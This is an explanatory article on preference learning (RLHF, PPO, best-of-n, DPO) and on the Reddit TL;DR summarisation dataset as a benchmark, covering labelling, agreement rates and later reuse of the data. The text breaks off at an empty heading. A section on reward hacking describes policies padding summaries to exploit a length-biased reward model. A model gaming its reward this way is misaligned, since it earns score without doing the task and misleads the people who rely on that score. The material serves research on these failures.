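# Single-task preference datasets as benchmarks for reward models and preference-trained policies

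## How models are trained from preferences

Learning from human preferences is a family of methods for training AI systems on judgments of the form "this output is better than that one". It suits tasks where people can recognise a good result more easily than they can write a rule for it. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with ChatGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes RLHF as now being one part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict large amounts of text. Post-training also includes training the model to imitate example answers and using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics.

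Training from preferences starts with a preference dataset, a collection of prompts, each with two or more responses and a label marking which response someone preferred. Researchers also use these datasets as benchmarks, training on one portion, testing on another and comparing methods by the results. In one of the most popular, every prompt is a Reddit post and every response is a short summary of it. How well results from such a narrow dataset generalize depends on what happens at each step between the label and the trained model.

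### One post and two summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out the pipeline on Reddit posts. One of their examples comes from a forum on wedding planning. The writer dreads shopping for a dress. Her mother left when she was 14, her future mother-in-law is coming along on Friday, and she fears she will break down and give offence. She is also struggling to get her bridal party together. Summary A reports doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party's ability to get things done. Summary B reports only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law. A covers more of the post but gets something wrong, since she never says she doubts whether to try on dresses. B is accurate and leaves most of the story out. Four labellers chose A and three chose B. (The researchers picked this pair to show a hard case.)

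A model has to write passable summaries before anyone can compare them, so the first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a pretrained language model learns to imitate examples. The model receives the forum's name, the post's title and text, and the marker "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read"). Training raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the summary that the post's author wrote. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the training loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym.

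Next, the researchers sample summaries from the SFT model and other sources, pair them up, and ask paid labellers to pick the better one in each pair. Most pairs go to a single labeller. With only one labeller, the wedding pair would enter the dataset as a win for A or for B, and the reward model would be trained without any record of the four-to-three split.

### From comparisons to a score

The reward model is trained on these choices. It starts as a copy of the SFT model with an added output layer that produces one score for a post and summary together. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, an open reproduction of the Reddit pipeline, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) read that score only at the token that ends the summary.

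What connects scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden strength $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two strengths:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

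A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means a predicted preference of about 73%, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. The wedding pair's four votes out of seven, or 57%, correspond to a gap of 0.29. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so a score means little by itself. Stiennon and colleagues fix the zero point by shifting all scores so that the reference summaries, which the posts' authors wrote, average zero.

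Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss on a single pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen summary scores 1 point higher than the other, 0.69 if the two tie, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. If the data included all seven votes on the wedding pair, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of 0.29. With a single vote, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so other pairs have to keep the model from becoming overconfident. Lambert notes that practitioners usually make just one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

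The Bradley–Terry model also treats disagreement as noise around one shared scale. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) makes the noise explicit by dividing the gap between two scores by a noise scale. At a noise scale of 2, a gap of 1 predicts that labellers will prefer the higher-scoring response only 62% of the time. But the wedding labellers may have disagreed only because some cared more about coverage and others about accuracy, a difference that a single score cannot record.

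### Training the policy against the score

The last step trains the policy, the model that will write the summaries. It starts from the SFT model, which also stays on in frozen form as the reference policy. The policy's reward for a summary is the reward model's score minus a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference policy's.

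Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one way of writing, and keeps its summaries close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where the scores are more likely to be accurate. Their largest trained policy had 6.7 billion parameters and ended at a KL divergence of 14 with $\beta$ at 0.05, so the average penalty was about 0.7 points of reward. A divergence of 14 means that, on a geometric average, the policy gives its summaries more than a million times the probability the reference policy would, or about 1.4 times per token for a summary of about 40 tokens.

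Stiennon and colleagues used a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this step. The policy writes a summary of the wedding post, the reward model scores the finished text, and the penalty is subtracted from the score. Another network, the value function, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. The difference between the actual result and this estimate is the advantage, $A$. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. To keep each update small, PPO maximises $\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A\big)$, where $\rho$ is a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the summary. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gives no further training signal in that batch once it has become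 20% more probable. PPO keeps three or four models in memory and generates new text throughout training, and the 6.7-billion-parameter run took about 320 GPU-days.

Best-of-n sampling needs no policy training. The SFT model writes $n$ summaries of the post, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. The extra computation happens at the time of use, since every request takes $n$ samples. The procedure amounts to a new policy whose KL divergence from the SFT model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. That gives 1.2 for 8 samples and 5.2 for 512, well short of the 14 that PPO reached. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect. They advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, so the lower figures do not show that best-of-n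 optimises less.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, drops both the separate reward model and the sampling. It starts from a mathematical fact about the penalised objective. For any reward function, the best possible policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponentiated reward, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response, and nobody can compute it in practice. But it is the same for both summaries of a post, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

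$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward-model loss with a log-ratio of probabilities in place of the score. Each step raises the probability of the chosen summary relative to that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the policy ranks the pair incorrectly. The loss depends only on the relative position of the two summaries. Lambert reports that in practice the probability of both responses often falls, with the rejected one falling further, and that the lost probability may go to responses outside the data. DPO is the best known of the direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

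### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

All of these methods increase a proxy reward, a learned and imperfect stand-in for what people want. Authors often use "reward hacking" and "reward overoptimization" interchangeably to describe what can go wrong. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list "reward overoptimization" among the synonyms and near relatives of reward hacking, and Aouad and colleagues treat the two as the same. Distinguishing them helps when reading benchmarks.

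Reward hacking is behaviour in which the policy gains reward through a flaw in the scoring, without doing the task better. Overoptimisation is the stage of training in which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. Either can occur without the other. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward models favoured longer summaries. A policy that pads its summaries to score higher is hacking the reward, even if its summaries are still improving overall for other reasons. Quality can also decline late in training without anyone being able to identify the behaviour responsible. Detecting hacking requires knowing which flaw to look for, whereas detecting overoptimisation requires only a trusted measure of quality, plotted over the course of training.

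A gap between the proxy reward and the true reward does not by itself show overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues analyse a simple case where the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting strongly on that proxy partly favours outputs with lucky noise, so the true reward is lower than the proxy predicts, but it never falls as selection gets stronger. It falls only if the proxy has some further fault. Lambert distinguishes overfitting, where a model does worse on new examples of the same measure, from overoptimisation, where a policy really does score better on a measure that was wrong to begin with. DPO can also overoptimise, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fits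 the results of direct alignment algorithms.

### What a preference benchmark can report

Benchmarks of this kind report up to four quantities.

| Quantity | How researchers compute it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model accuracy | Share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score | Comparisons that played no part in training |
| True reward against KL divergence | Average true reward at each distance from the reference policy | A scoring rule that counts as the truth |
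| Win rate | Share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's output to a fixed opponent's | A judge and an opponent |
| Performance on another kind of input | Usually one of the measures above, on prompts from a different source | A second set of prompts |

Accuracy measures only the reward model. It cannot reach 100% when people disagree about pairs like the wedding one. It is also measured on existing summaries, whereas PPO may lead the policy to write summaries unlike any in the held-out pairs.

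Plotting true reward against KL divergence requires knowing the true reward, which is unknown for real summaries. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this problem by using a simpler task, in which a policy continued the opening of a film review in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier both to label the training pairs and to measure the outcome. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model in place of human labellers and called its score the gold reward.

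Win rates avoid the problem by having a judge compare outputs. On the Reddit data, the judge usually compares the model's summary with the reference summary written by the post's author, so a win rate of 50% means the judge prefers each equally often. The judge may be a group of labellers or, as in the DPO experiments, a language model such as GPT-4.

To measure the last quantity, Stiennon et al. and Rafailov et al. both had their Reddit-trained policies summarise news articles. This changes the type of text the policy reads, but the task is still summarisation.

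A single paper may take these numbers from different tasks. Rafailov and colleagues report a reward-against-KL curve, win rates and a test on news articles, but the curve comes from film reviews, and the news test used policies trained to summarise Reddit posts. Their paper therefore does not show how DPO trades true reward against KL divergence in summarisation.

### What "single-task" means

In a single-task dataset, all the prompts ask for the same kind of output. This is a matter of degree, and at least three things can vary separately: the output format, the quality criteria and the labelling team. In the Reddit data, the output is a summary of fewer than 48 tokens. Stiennon and colleagues told their labellers to look first at whether a summary captures the essence of the post, then at clarity and accuracy, and after those at purpose, concision and style. A team with other priorities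 might have judged the wedding pair differently. The researchers hired labellers through a freelancing platform and two labelling companies, trained them all on shared examples, and kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The labels therefore reflect, by design, one group's idea of a good summary.

By these standards the film-review task is even narrower, since it has only one criterion and its labeller is a classifier. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues also used, is much broader. All its responses come from an assistant, but the requests range from astrophysics to relationship advice, and a good answer to one has little in common with a good answer to the other. Aouad and colleagues used a still broader set of prompts, drawn from a public chat platform where users ask for code, mathematics and much else. The Reddit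 dataset is near the narrow end on all three counts, although its posts vary a good deal in subject.

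## What the Reddit TL;DR dataset contains

The TL;DR dataset combines Reddit posts, the posters' own summaries, and human comparisons between pairs of summaries. Stiennon and colleagues released it with their 2020 paper. They designed much of it in response to problems in a project that several of them had finished the year before.

### The 2019 project

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. The news articles came from CNN/DailyMail, a standard dataset that pairs each article with the news site's highlights. Scale AI labellers saw four summaries at a time and picked the best. The researchers trained their main models on 60,000 of these choices. They collected the labels while the policy was training and retrained the reward model 19 times.

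Labellers preferred the model's summary to the reference summary on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the input 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. It copied somewhat selectively, opening 28% of its Reddit summaries with the post's first three words, but only 0.2% when the post began with a filler such as "hi" or "so". Labellers still slightly preferred lead-3, an untrained baseline that copies the first three sentences, to the model.

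Labellers may have preferred copied sentences because copying is an easy way to be accurate. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and said nothing against copying. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, they found 26 accurate ones from the copying model and 8 from a model trained only to imitate reference summaries. Accuracy doesn't explain why labellers ranked copied sentences so far above the summaries that the original posters had written. The researchers suspected that some labellers were mainly checking for copying, which is much quicker than judging a paraphrase.

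The agreement rates suggest that labellers and researchers were applying different standards. On Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time. A labeller and a researcher did so only 38% of the time, against 25% for random choice. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 46% for labellers and researchers, which in the appendix is the rate between two labellers.)

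Collecting labels during training made this hard to catch. By the time quality checks identified a poor labeller, the reward model had already been trained on some of that person's choices. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that future projects should collect labels in large batches and keep the reward model fixed while the policy trains.

Böhm and colleagues (2019) worked on a similar idea at the same time, using only news articles. According to Stiennon and colleagues, Böhm's team learned a reward function from human ratings of 2,500 summaries. People preferred summaries from a policy trained on this reward function to those from a policy trained on ROUGE, an automatic score based on the words a summary shares with a reference.

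### Why Reddit and not news

For the follow-up, Stiennon and colleagues trained only on Reddit posts and kept CNN/DailyMail as a test of transfer, mainly because copying works too well on news. On a scale from 1 to 7, their labellers gave an average of 6.23 to lead-3 summaries, which copy the first three sentences of an article, and 5.54 to the reference summaries. Lead-3 summaries are about 50% longer, but their estimated rating after adjusting for length was still higher than the references', at 5.68. A model that imitated the reference summaries perfectly would therefore do no better than copying the first three sentences.

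The researchers then checked 143 of these judgments for labeller mistakes. In 20 cases, lead-3 had won by 3 points or more. In 13 of the 20, the reference summary left out a key point, often because the highlights were written for readers who had seen the headline, which the dataset doesn't include. In 10 of the 20, it contained information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the labellers were right and the reference summaries were poor.

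On Reddit, simple copying did badly with the new labellers, whereas the 2019 labellers preferred lead-3 to the reference summary on 97% of posts. Both projects drew on the same collection of posts, so how well copying does seems to depend heavily on who the labellers are and what instructions they receive. However, the reference summaries had also changed, since the 2020 project filtered out many of the weaker ones.

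### Filtering the posts

The collection, which Völske and colleagues published in 2017, has about 3 million posts. Stiennon and colleagues cut it down in two stages. In the first, they removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates, all comments, and posts that were updates to earlier ones. They also removed posts on topics such as suicide and graphic sex, posts longer than 512 tokens, and every post from outside a list of forums a general reader could follow. This left 287,790 posts. They used this larger set for reinforcement learning, because that step needs only the posts.

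In the second stage, the researchers dropped summaries that had too much profanity, began with words such as "Edit" or "P.S.", or fell outside a range of 24 to 48 tokens. The final dataset has 123,169 posts with reference summaries, about 5% of them held out for validation. The trained policies tend to write close to the upper limit, so without the length limits, very short reference summaries would have made a fair comparison at equal length impossible.

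The reward model later scored the discarded summaries more than 0.5 points lower on average than the remaining ones, which Stiennon and colleagues take as evidence that the filter removed weaker summaries. This evidence is not independent of the filter, because their reward model tends to give longer summaries higher scores and the filter removed short summaries, among others.

Most of the posts are about relationships. The dataset draws on 29 forums, including ones on running, personal finance and dog training, but r/relationships alone supplies 54% of the training posts. Smaller forums on dating and break-ups bring the share to about two thirds. Of the 116,722 posts, 433 come from the wedding-planning forum and 114 from the cooking forum. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that this is "a fairly specific domain". In most of these posts, someone describes a situation and asks strangers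 what to do, so a good summary usually has to include the question as well as the story.

### Collecting the comparisons

The new project switched to collecting comparisons in batches, as planned. The researchers sent labelers a large set of comparisons, retrained the reward model on everything collected so far, trained new policies against it, and sent labelers samples from those policies. They chose which policies to sample as they went, and say that a more systematic plan would probably have worked just as well.

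They also changed the task. Labellers now compared two summaries instead of four. Before seeing the post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss. Then they read the post and marked their preference on a 9-point scale.

The researchers supervised labellers much more closely than in 2019. During paid training, labellers saw some of the researchers' own choices and the reasons for them. Afterwards they could ask questions in a shared chat room, at office hours or on video calls. Between 10% and 20% of the questions assigned to each labeller came from a common pool. The researchers used these to compare labellers, and dismissed the weakest. Most batches also repeated one standard comparison, between supervised samples and reference summaries, to detect drift in the labellers' standards, and the researchers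 found none beyond noise.

The table compares agreement in the two projects. The 2020 figures cover only pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, where the researchers had labelled the most examples themselves.

| Agreement between | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 50% |
| Labeller and researcher | 38% | 77% |
| Two researchers | 61% | 73% |
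| Two labellers | 46% | 69% |

The columns have different chance levels, so the figures are best compared within each column. In 2019, labellers fell 23 points short of the researchers' agreement with one another. In 2020, the two were about the same, since the figures of 77% for labellers and 73% for researchers have standard errors of 2 and 4 points.

Stiennon and colleagues estimate that labellers agree with researchers 73% of the time across the whole training set. The rate ranges from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best on the easiest. Some of the disagreement comes from haste or oversight. When researchers discussed a pair, their agreement rose to about 95%. Using the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the project still collected only one label for most pairs so it could cover more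 of them. Discarding the less confident labels, or the labels of less reliable workers, did not make the reward model more accurate.

### The released files

Each comparison in the release includes the post, its title and forum, the two summaries, and the source of each. It also has the labeller's choice, an anonymous identifier for the labeller, a batch number, and, in many cases, the labeller's notes and rating.

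The documentation includes an example from a legal-advice forum, in which a driver in the Netherlands asks how to get an investigation into the speed of the car that hit theirs. A PPO policy trained against an earlier version of the reward model wrote one summary, which mistakes the 2–3 metres the car slid for "2-3m damage" to the car. The post's author wrote the other, which asks how to get an investigation. Before reading the post, the labeller wrote "Unclear what happened" about the author's summary, but still chose it, with a rating of 8.

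The confidence rating is easy to misread. Stiennon and colleagues describe a scale from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other, so a 1 should indicate as much confidence as a 9. Huang and colleagues read it as a scale from low to high confidence, and they are puzzled that their largest reward model agrees with 80% of the labels marked 1. Their results fit a two-sided scale much better. Accuracy is highest at the two ends and drops to 58–59% at 4 and 6, and no pairs are rated 5, the point of indifference.

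A minority of summary pairs have many labels. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) show a pair about a road trip on which labellers split 11 to 11, and another about a relationship with a married man on which all 22 preferred the same summary.

The 2020 paper and the documentation both say the dataset has 64,832 comparisons, but Huang and colleagues count 92,858 in the released training split, or 43% more. Neither paper explains the difference. The 2020 paper lists 46 pairings of summary sources. All 46 appear in the released split, 45 of them with larger counts. The release also has a 47th pairing, with 5,614 comparisons between samples from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model. A reward model trained on the public files is therefore trained on more data than the 2020 paper describes, and is not quite comparable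 to one trained on the dataset in the paper.

The 47 pairings vary widely in size. More than half of the training comparisons involve only reference summaries and samples from two early supervised models, with 750 million and 1.3 billion parameters. About a fifth include a summary from a policy trained with PPO, and none of those policies is larger than 1.3 billion parameters. The training split gives a reward model few examples of the kind of text that a strongly optimised policy writes, and none from the best policy in the paper.

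The validation split is far more varied, with 241 pairings. Some of its summaries come from models with no summarisation training, some are just the post's title, and others come from policies that the researchers deliberately over-optimised. A further 7 pairings cover news articles. The validation split is therefore not a random sample of the same data as the training split, and Huang and colleagues regard it as a test of generalisation. The researchers used one part of it, `valid1`, to select models and kept the other, `valid2`, for final evaluations.

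The length limit applies only to the reference summaries. Summaries in the comparisons have up to 169 tokens, while the longest reference summary has 53 with the same tokeniser. (The limit of 48 is counted with a different one.) The median length is 32 tokens for preferred summaries and 30 for rejected ones, so length is only weakly related to preference overall. The long summaries matter most for DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons and may make it more likely to write summaries over the limit.

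### How the first policies performed

The paper's main result is that a small policy trained on human feedback beat a much larger one trained by supervised learning. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback policy's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. For the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback policy, the figure was around 70%. Labellers also gave this larger policy's summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries. The largest improvement was in coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary includes.

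Training on feedback did not make the policies copy more. Measured by shared word pairs, the larger feedback policy copied 46% of its text from the post, slightly less than the supervised model's 49%. Better labelling may not be the only reason. Ziegler and colleagues had also tried starting from a supervised model, as the 2020 project did, and this alone cut whole-sentence copying on Reddit from 71% to 6%. But on 80% of posts their labellers preferred the model that copied more, so the 2019 labels still favoured copying.

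Length is a more serious complication, because the feedback policies wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. To control for length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the preferred summary from the policies that wrote the pair and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the expected preference at equal length. The adjustment lowers the larger policy's win rate against the reference summaries by about 5 points, to roughly 65%, and removes about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised training at that size. It assumes that extra length helps every policy equally. It may also remove too much of the length effect, since choosing how much to include, within the limit, is part of writing a summary.

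The researchers point out another limitation of the comparison with supervised training. The supervised models learned only from summaries written by Reddit users, while the feedback policies started from the same summaries and also benefited from thousands of hours of paid labelling. The researchers could not afford to pay people to spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries for the supervised models. The result shows that adding human comparisons to this dataset helps a great deal, but not that comparisons are a better use of labellers' time than demonstrations.

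The researchers also tested the policies on CNN/DailyMail without further training. Labellers rated each summary from 1 to 7, following slightly different instructions that put less weight on fluency.

| Source of the news summary | Average length (characters) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
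| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| 6.7B model, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| 6.7B model, human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, pretraining only | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B model, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |

Feedback training clearly carried over better than imitation. The feedback policy came close to a model of the same size trained on news summaries, while the model that had only imitated Reddit summaries scored below one with no summarisation training. Coming close to the reference summaries means less, because the researchers had found them poor. Ranking the table's entries by rating gives the same order as ranking them by length.

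OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, goes further and reports that the feedback policy beats the reference summaries once length is controlled. The paper is more careful, noting that the two sets of summaries hardly overlap in length. It estimates that 100 extra characters add 0.87 points to the policy's rating but only 0.14 to that of the reference summaries. By these estimates, the policy's summaries would score about 6.5 if they were as long as the reference summaries, putting them well ahead. If the reference summaries were instead as short as the policy's, they would score about 5.35, still slightly above the policy's 5.25.

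## Why single-task datasets became the usual testbeds

OpenAI's release let other groups test new methods on Reddit summaries without hiring labellers. In 2024, Huang and colleagues called the Reddit dataset, TL;DR, one of the most popular benchmarks for RLHF, along with Anthropic's dialogues and AlpacaFarm, which simulates human feedback on instruction-following. They rebuilt OpenAI's summarisation pipeline from scratch and published the code, models and training logs. They also explain why researchers choose this task and show how much can go wrong even though it is simple.

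### Cheap to run, and supposedly easy to judge

Huang and colleagues list three obstacles to reproducing RLHF for general assistants. Small implementation details can decide whether training is stable, runs take a long time, and open-ended answers, such as 800 lines of generated code, are hard to grade. Summarising Reddit posts makes runs shorter and answers easier to grade. The prompts have at most 512 tokens and the summaries at most 53, so researchers can fix mistakes and try again sooner.

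Short outputs save the most computation in reinforcement learning, where the policy generates new text throughout training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that keeps updating the reward model as the policy changes. Its summarisation run sampled a million summaries of up to 50 tokens, and its dialogue run sampled 51,200 replies of up to 512 tokens. At those limits the summaries total 50 million tokens and the replies 26 million, so the summarisation run got about 20 times as many samples from about twice as much text.

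Limited hardware can determine which benchmark a group uses. Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) say in *HAEPO* that they left out AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two tests of general chat ability, partly because they lacked the GPU memory, and used TL;DR as a lightweight substitute. Their runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 20 to 28 minutes, compared with about 320 GPU-days for OpenAI's largest policy in 2020. But the two experiments have little in common beyond the posts. Trivedi and colleagues used 1,000 supervised examples and 1,000 updates, and their reward was a hand-built mix of word overlap, similarity in meaning and closeness in length, with no human comparisons.

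Huang and colleagues also argue that summaries are much easier to evaluate than general answers, since they are short and the bad ones usually have inaccuracies, gaps or invented facts. That is plausible for clear failures, but less so when both summaries are decent. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two authors each judged the same 50 pairs of outputs on two tasks. They agreed on 80% of the pairs of dialogue replies but only 60% of the pairs of summaries. Guessing would give about 50% agreement.

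Fifty pairs is a small sample, but two judge models showed the same pattern on 2,048 prompts for each of five policies. They agreed on 84% of dialogue pairs and 66% of summary pairs. Part of that gap arises because two judges agree more often by chance when one side wins most of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.44 for dialogue and 0.30 for summaries. Summaries are quicker to read than long answers, but choosing the better of two summaries seems to be no easier.

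### The open reproduction

Huang and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models released in 2023. For each size, they ran supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO with four random seeds, producing 36 models. They used a learning rate of 0.000003 for every stage and size, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good rate separately at each stage.

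Larger models did better at every stage. Average reward-model accuracy on the validation comparisons rose from 63% to 67% to 69% across the three model sizes. The best 6.9-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time, and the two larger sizes outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter policy that OpenAI had released. GPT-3.5 was the judge, so the 80% is not comparable with the 70% win rate that OpenAI's labellers gave its best policy. As in 2020, the PPO policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised models, and their win rate rose with length. They still beat the supervised models at similar relative summary lengths.

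The smallest policy, with 1 billion parameters, was trained with four seeds, and two of the resulting policies learned to run words together without spaces. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time, although both had earned more reward than the other runs. With only one seed, the reported result could have been either a working policy or a broken one.

The paper lists 25 implementation details. One is to switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. PPO compares a token's probability before and after an update, and dropout can make the two differ even if the weights have not changed. Another detail concerns the training data. OpenAI trained on a million episodes, each a single summary, and Huang and colleagues guessed that it had gone through the 116,722 supervised posts about 8.6 times. The 2020 paper says OpenAI used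 the larger set of 287,790 posts for this step, which would make about 3.5 passes. The reproduction, though careful, may therefore have trained on different data from OpenAI's.

A small implementation mistake can look like a property of the algorithm. Sequences in a training batch must all have the same length, so the software pads the short ones with a special token and leaves that token out of the loss. Each summary also ends with an end-of-text token, which teaches the model where to stop. A common shortcut is to use the end-of-text token for padding too, which can leave it out of the loss everywhere and keep the model from learning to stop.

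Suppose a 30-token summary is padded to 53 positions, with the end-of-text token at position 31 and padding after it. If the padding has its own token, the loss covers the first 31 positions. If the padding shares the end-of-text token, masking it also removes position 31 from the loss, so the model gets no training on when to stop. Huang and colleagues warn that such a model will often keep writing without end.

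The fault then affects reinforcement learning. The reward model's score is meaningful only at the end-of-text token, so a summary without one has no valid score. The reproduction gives these summaries a fixed reward of −1, which it describes as probably similar to what OpenAI did. If nearly every summary lacked the token, nearly all would get −1 and PPO would have little to learn from. Without the fixed reward, the policy might produce longer text, and a judge that favours length could rate it higher. The effect of a padding error could then be mistaken for an improvement from the training algorithm.

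### How the dataset passed from paper to paper

Public outputs also let a new method compete with an old one that nobody has to rerun. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, proposed a simpler alternative to PPO, with the loss

$$\max\big(0,\ \delta - \log \pi(y_c \mid x) + \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi(y_{\mathrm{target}} \mid x)$$

The first part pushes the log-probability of the preferred summary above that of the rejected one by a margin $\delta$ and is zero once the margin is reached. The second part keeps the policy close to either the reference summary or the best of the policy's own samples.

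Zhao and colleagues considered PPO hard to implement and tune correctly, so they used summaries that OpenAI's largest PPO policy had already written. Crowdworkers compared these with summaries from the team's own 770-million-parameter policy and preferred the new policy's summaries 66% of the time. Reusing OpenAI's summaries avoided putting PPO at a disadvantage through bad tuning, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm. The new policy started from a different base model and learned from the choices of an 11-billion-parameter ranking model. Its summaries were also longer, at 37 words against 33, and at similar lengths the two policies did about equally well.

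DPO came out the same month, with TL;DR as one of its three tasks. Later that year, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) asked in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* whether a language model could replace human labellers. They trained the smallest PaLM 2 model on preferences from a much larger one and had people judge the results. On summaries, the judges preferred the AI-feedback policy to the supervised model 71% of the time and preferred the human-feedback policy to it 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. On harmless dialogue, the judges rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's replies harmless, compared with 76% of the human-feedback policy's, a difference that testing on summaries alone would have missed.

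Lee and colleagues also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which draws on votes for Reddit comments. After they corrected for length, neither kind of feedback clearly improved on the supervised model, and they did not include the dataset among their main tasks. That was reasonable, since two methods can't be usefully compared on a benchmark where neither works. But if many groups choose datasets this way, the ones that stay in use will be those on which preference training works well.

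*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes two summaries as input and predicts which one people would choose. TL;DR was its only language task, and the paper describes the experiment as a proof of concept. Small policies and short outputs made it possible to compare 14 policies with one another, using about 1,000 summary pairs for each pair of policies. PaLM 2 was a second judge. WARM, a 2024 method that averages the weights of several reward models, also used TL;DR.

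The mismatch between the 2020 paper's count of comparisons and the released files carries over into later work. Zhao and colleagues give the lower count, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives roughly the higher one, and *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) gives 179,000. That total matches the combined size of the public training and validation splits, which *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports as 93,000 and 86,000.

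### Use in 2025 and 2026

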